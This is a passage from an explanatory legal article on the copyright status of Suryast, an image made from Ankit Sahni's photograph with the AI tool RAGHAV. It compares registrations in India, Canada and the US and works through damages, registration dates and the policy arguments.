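| Does the statute have a rule for computer-generated works? | No | Yes, since 1994 | No |
| Authors named in the first application for Suryast | Sahni and RAGHAV | Sahni and RAGHAV | Sahni and RAGHAV |
| Result | Final refusal in December 2023 | Registered in November 2020; withdrawal notice a year later | Registered in December 2021; court challenge pending |

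India's examination of copyright applications can be thorough. The Delhi High Court's *Dr. Stephen L. Thaler versus Union of India & Anr* (2026) describes how the Registrar examined Thaler's application, sent him a letter listing problems with it and scheduled a hearing. Those steps took years, and the judge had to tell the Registrar to speed up. Sahni's registration shows that an office that examines applications can still register a work with an AI listed as co-author.

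Canada has no special rule on who is the author of a computer-generated work, which leaves both sides room to argue. Deeth Williams Wall notes that Britain, Ireland and New Zealand have legislated such rules, and says any change in Canada is for Parliament to make. But the British rule, like India's, assigns authorship to a person, so it offers a model for recognising Sahni as an author without recognising RAGHAV.

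### Why a foreign registration does not bind a US court

Copyright law is territorial, so a picture made in New Delhi can have copyright in one country and none in another. India, Canada and the United States all belong to the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Each member must give foreign authors the protection it gives its own, but it need not accept another member's decision about what qualifies. Under section 104(c) of the US Copyright Act, the treaty neither expands nor reduces the rights available under American law.

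The *Bridgeman* case, about exact photographs of old paintings, applied this principle. The plaintiff, a British company, claimed British copyright, but the judge held that US law decided whether the photographs qualified for protection in the United States. Canadian courts also expect foreigners to meet local law. Canadian Lawyer's *Foreign parties did not prove copyright's subsistence in Canada* reports a Federal Court case in which the foreign parties failed to do so.

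US courts sometimes use foreign law to decide who owns a work. In *Itar-Tass v. Russian Kurier* (1998), a federal appeals court in New York applied Russian law to the ownership of articles from Russian newspapers. Sahni's company could cite that case and argue that under Indian law the person who caused Suryast to be created owns it. But the judge would first have to find that Suryast has a US copyright, and India's rule cannot satisfy the US requirement of human authorship.

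The foreign certificates are not very persuasive evidence either. Canada issued its certificate without judging the picture, and the Indian office later came to doubt the one it had issued. Both certificates name RAGHAV as an author, which contradicts the company's position in the Los Angeles lawsuit.

India's statute helps critics of US law who side with the company more than India's certificate helps the company itself. Under a rule that the author is whoever caused a work to be made, Sahni would have a good claim to the whole image without showing that he controlled the brush strokes. The US Office asked who controlled the expression because the American statute has no such rule. Congress could add one, but the judge in Los Angeles has no power to do so.

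## What would registration give Sahni that the photograph's copyright does not?

Registering Suryast would give Sahni fairly little extra protection against someone who copies the whole picture, because the copyright in his photograph already covers the composition. He can also register the photograph by itself, as the Review Board invited him to do. The lawsuit could therefore gain him only rights in the Van Gogh-like colours and strokes, and a 2021 registration date, which could be more valuable than those rights.

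### Damages that depend on the date

Any copyright owner who wins an infringement case can ask for an order to stop the copying, compensation for losses, and the infringer's profits. An owner who registered in time can also ask the court to make the infringer pay the owner's legal fees, and can choose statutory damages instead of compensation and profits. The court sets statutory damages within a fixed range, without proof of what the owner lost.

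*17 U.S.C. § 504. Remedies for infringement* sets statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was wilful, and the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer proves that he had no reason to know he was infringing.

An infringer pays one award of statutory damages per work, however many copies he makes, according to House committee notes published by GovInfo. Registering both the photo and Suryast would probably not double the award, because section 504(c) counts all the parts of a derivative work as one work.

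Section 412, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Notice, Deposit, and Registration*, rules out statutory damages and attorney's fees if the infringement began before the registration took effect. Owners have a grace period of three months after a work's first publication in which to register. According to GovInfo, the House committee wanted this period to protect newsworthy or suddenly popular works, which people may copy before the owner has had a chance to register. Continuing infringement counts as beginning with its first act. In *Derek Andrew v. Poof Apparel* (2008), the Ninth Circuit refused statutory damages against a clothing company that had started infringing before the registration and continued in the same way afterwards.

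If Sahni registered the photo in December 2026, he could get statutory damages only for infringements that began after that, unless the photo was newly published. A registration for Suryast could cover earlier infringements, because it would be backdated, probably to 1 December 2021, if a court finds that the Office should have accepted his application. He could then claim statutory damages from someone who began copying Suryast in 2023.

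He might lose that advantage by accepting a narrower claim, because a new application that disclaimed the AI material would have a new date. Amending the old application would be better, if the Office allowed that after a court sent it back.

The date also affects whether a registered copyright is presumed valid. The presumption is automatic only if the work is registered no later than five years after it was first published. If Sahni first published the photo in 2020, he is now too late to get the automatic presumption for it, but he would still be in time for Suryast if that was first published in 2021.

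### Is Suryast a "United States work"?

Only a United States work has to be registered before its owner can sue, and Suryast probably isn't one. For an unpublished picture, status under *17 U.S.C. § 101. Definitions* depends on the author's nationality or residence, and Sahni practises law in New Delhi. The company's American name doesn't change this, because the rule considers the author and the place of first publication, not the current copyright owner.

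Suryast is also outside the rule if Sahni first published it in India. The Review Board's decision does not give a place of publication. CIPPIC's *Notice of Application* (2024) records the Indian registration of November 2020, but registering a picture is not publishing it. Publication means distributing copies to the public, or offering them to a group for further distribution or display. Showing a picture is not enough, so Suryast may never have been published in the legal sense. Sahni's US application should show whether and where it was published, since applicants must give the date and country of first publication for any published work.

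If Sahni first published the picture online, a court might have to decide whether that also published it in the United States. In *Moberg v. 33T* (2009), a federal judge in Delaware held that putting a Swedish photographer's pictures on a German website did not publish them in the United States at the same time. But in *Kernel Records v. Mosley* (2012), a federal appeals court in Atlanta required a Finnish record company to prove that its recording had first come out abroad, and the company failed. Sahni should therefore be ready to prove where and when he first released the picture.

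Even if Suryast is a United States work, Sahni could sue an infringer because the Office has refused to register it. The Office has never refused to register the photo, so he would have to register it before suing. He therefore does not need to win the Los Angeles case to sue over Suryast, but the limits on statutory damages and fees apply even to foreign works.

### A seller prints Suryast on posters

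Suppose a seller starts printing Suryast on posters in 2027 without permission. She sells 1,000 at $20 each and spends $12,000 on paper, printing and postage, leaving a profit of $8,000. Assume that Sahni owns both copyrights, that he lost no sales, and that half the profit came from the Van Gogh look.

| Registered before the first sale | What Sahni must prove | Profits he could recover | Statutory damages instead of profits |
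|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | He took the photo, and the posters copy its composition | $4,000 | None |
| The photo | The posters copy its composition | $4,000 | $750 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 if wilful |
| Suryast, with the AI material disclaimed | The posters copy the composition as it appears in Suryast | $4,000 | The same range |
| Suryast in full | The posters copy Suryast, and he made the strokes if the seller disputes it | $8,000 | The same range |

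The judge could stop the sales in every case. In the last three, the judge could also order the seller to pay Sahni's legal fees, which could easily exceed the seller's profit.

If nothing were registered, Sahni would have little reason to sue over $4,000. He might get more, because he has to prove only the seller's revenue of $20,000, while she has to prove her expenses and how much of the profit came from something other than his work. If she could not show that people bought the posters for the Van Gogh look, he could ask for the full $8,000. He could also argue that he authored the strokes, but he would have to prove it without a presumption in his favour.

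Registering the photo would give Sahni most of what registering Suryast would. Someone selling posters copied from Suryast may never have seen the photo, but copying a picture that contains his composition can still infringe the photo's copyright. Sahni would have to show that the posters, which look just like Suryast, are substantially similar to the photo. The seller would quote his lawyer's 2023 argument that Suryast and the photo are not substantially similar. That would be embarrassing, but a judge probably wouldn't hold him to an argument that the Copyright Office's Review Board didn't accept.

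A limited registration of Suryast would help with that problem. The certificate would list the surviving composition as Sahni's work, and the judge would compare the posters with Suryast itself. They would match, though the judge would have to ignore the disclaimed colours and strokes. The money Sahni could recover would be about the same as with the photo's copyright.

A full registration would let Sahni claim the profit from the Van Gogh look as well. The seller could challenge the registration using the Board's findings and Sahni's own statements about who made the strokes. A ruling for the company against the Copyright Office would not stop her from doing so, because she was not a party to that case. The range of statutory damages would not change, although a judge might choose a higher figure within it.

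The seller might also argue that she infringed innocently because the Office had publicly refused to register the picture for lack of human authorship. If the judge agreed, the minimum award would fall to $200. But in the same decision the Board invited Sahni to register the photo, which gave readers reason to wonder whether the composition was protected. Sahni could block the innocence defence by putting a copyright notice on the copies he publishes. Under section 401(d), courts normally give no weight to that defence if the defendant had access to such copies.

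For a dispute this small, the Copyright Claims Board, the Copyright Office's small-claims tribunal, may matter more than a federal court. It can award up to $30,000 in total, and up to $7,500 in statutory damages for a work registered too late to qualify for them in court. The Board does not hear claims over works the Office has refused to register, which excludes Suryast for now, but Sahni could bring a claim over the photo once he had applied to register it. If the seller opted out, Sahni's remaining option would be federal court.

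### A different sunset, or only the brushwork

If a rival photographed another building at sunset and gave the picture a Van Gogh look, Sahni would lose in all four situations, even with a full registration, because the rival would not have copied his composition.

Using AI doesn't make it easier to prove copying either. In July 2026, a New York federal judge dismissed a freelance artist's claim that the publisher Hachette had used AI to turn his art into covers for Sandra Brown's novels. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that the artist had not shown that the covers were substantially similar to his pictures.

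If someone cut a patch of swirling sky out of Suryast and printed it on scarves, they would be copying only the brushwork. The patch would contain no roofline and too little of the layout for the photo's copyright to help Sahni, and a registration that disclaimed the AI material would not help either. Only a full registration would give him a serious claim, and he would have to defend his authorship of strokes that he once said RAGHAV had contributed.

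That claim has little commercial value. A scarf maker who wanted similar swirls could give "The Starry Night" and a different photograph to a style transfer program, or crop the painting itself. A person who independently produces a similar pattern does not infringe copyright.

### What the outcome would mean for others

A ruling by the Los Angeles judge would not bind other courts, but a Ninth Circuit ruling would bind federal trial courts in the western states. The effect of either ruling would also depend on the court's reasons.

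Photographers who use AI editing would benefit most if the company won by arguing that the photo and Suryast are one work. They could then register the finished picture for the composition they created with the camera. If the company lost on that point, photographers could still register the unedited photo, ideally before publishing any version of it. The Office accepts up to 750 photographs in one group application, so this need not be expensive, but photographers would have to keep their originals and remember to file.

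A ruling based on Sahni's photo would barely help people who work only from text prompts. They would need a court to accept that choosing a style or a setting can amount to authorship of the result. Jason Allen's case in Colorado tests their position more directly. They also have more to lose, because they have no earlier photograph to rely on. PetaPixel quotes Allen as saying that the Office's refusal left him with "no recourse" against people who copy his Midjourney picture. This slightly overstates the problem, since he too can sue them as a refused applicant, but he would have to prove that his prompts made him the author or rely on his Photoshop edits.

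If the company lost, people who want AI images to be free to use would gain less than they might expect. They could use the strokes freely, but the composition would still belong to whoever owns the photo's copyright, so they couldn't safely print the whole of Suryast. They also often can't tell from a finished picture whether it started with someone's photograph.

### Should copyright cover more of these pictures?

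The usual argument for wider protection is that people create more works when they can own them. Some commenters told the U.S. Copyright Office that protecting AI output would lead to more works and so benefit culture and knowledge. According to CIPPIC's summary, Sahni argues in his Canadian case that protecting works made with AI assistance encourages innovation.

Suryast is a poor example of this. The photo had copyright before Sahni ran it through RAGHAV, and to make the Van Gogh version he only had to choose a second picture and a number for how strongly to apply its style. In its 2024 application, CIPPIC also doubted that Sahni wanted to protect his creativity at all. It said he wanted to force countries to deal with AI authorship, a motive it called "more principled, but misguided." The incentive argument is stronger for an artist who spends weeks directing and correcting a program,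 though she can often register her own changes already.

Certainty is a better reason. Many commenters asked the U.S. Copyright Office for clearer rules. Under its present approach, an artist who mixes her own work with AI output may not know how much of the picture she can license or defend. A rule that gave the person who ran the program copyright in the whole picture would be easier to apply, but the Office concluded that courts could resolve these questions under existing law.

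The main argument against wider protection is the volume of work AI can produce. A post on IPOsgoode, a law blog at York University, notes that AI can "create" work exponentially faster than people can. Someone could run a single sunset photo through each of the 79,433 paintings that Ghiasi and colleagues used for training, and claim copyright in the colours and strokes of every result. Most of those claims would fail in court against people who had never seen the pictures, but a threatening letter costs little to send. Commenters also warned the U.S. Copyright Office that a flood of AI output would weaken people's incentive to create.

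CIPPIC told the Canadian court that automatic registration may "impoverish the public domain" and let people claim content that is not original. In its 2024 application, it added that a certificate's legal presumptions burden users and defendants. This concern applies less to the United States, where an examiner checks each claim. A certificate limited to Sahni's composition would also remove nothing from the public domain that his photo's copyright doesn't already cover. The concern is stronger for a full registration, because a user would then have to disprove Sahni's authorship of strokes that, on the evidence, he did not choose.
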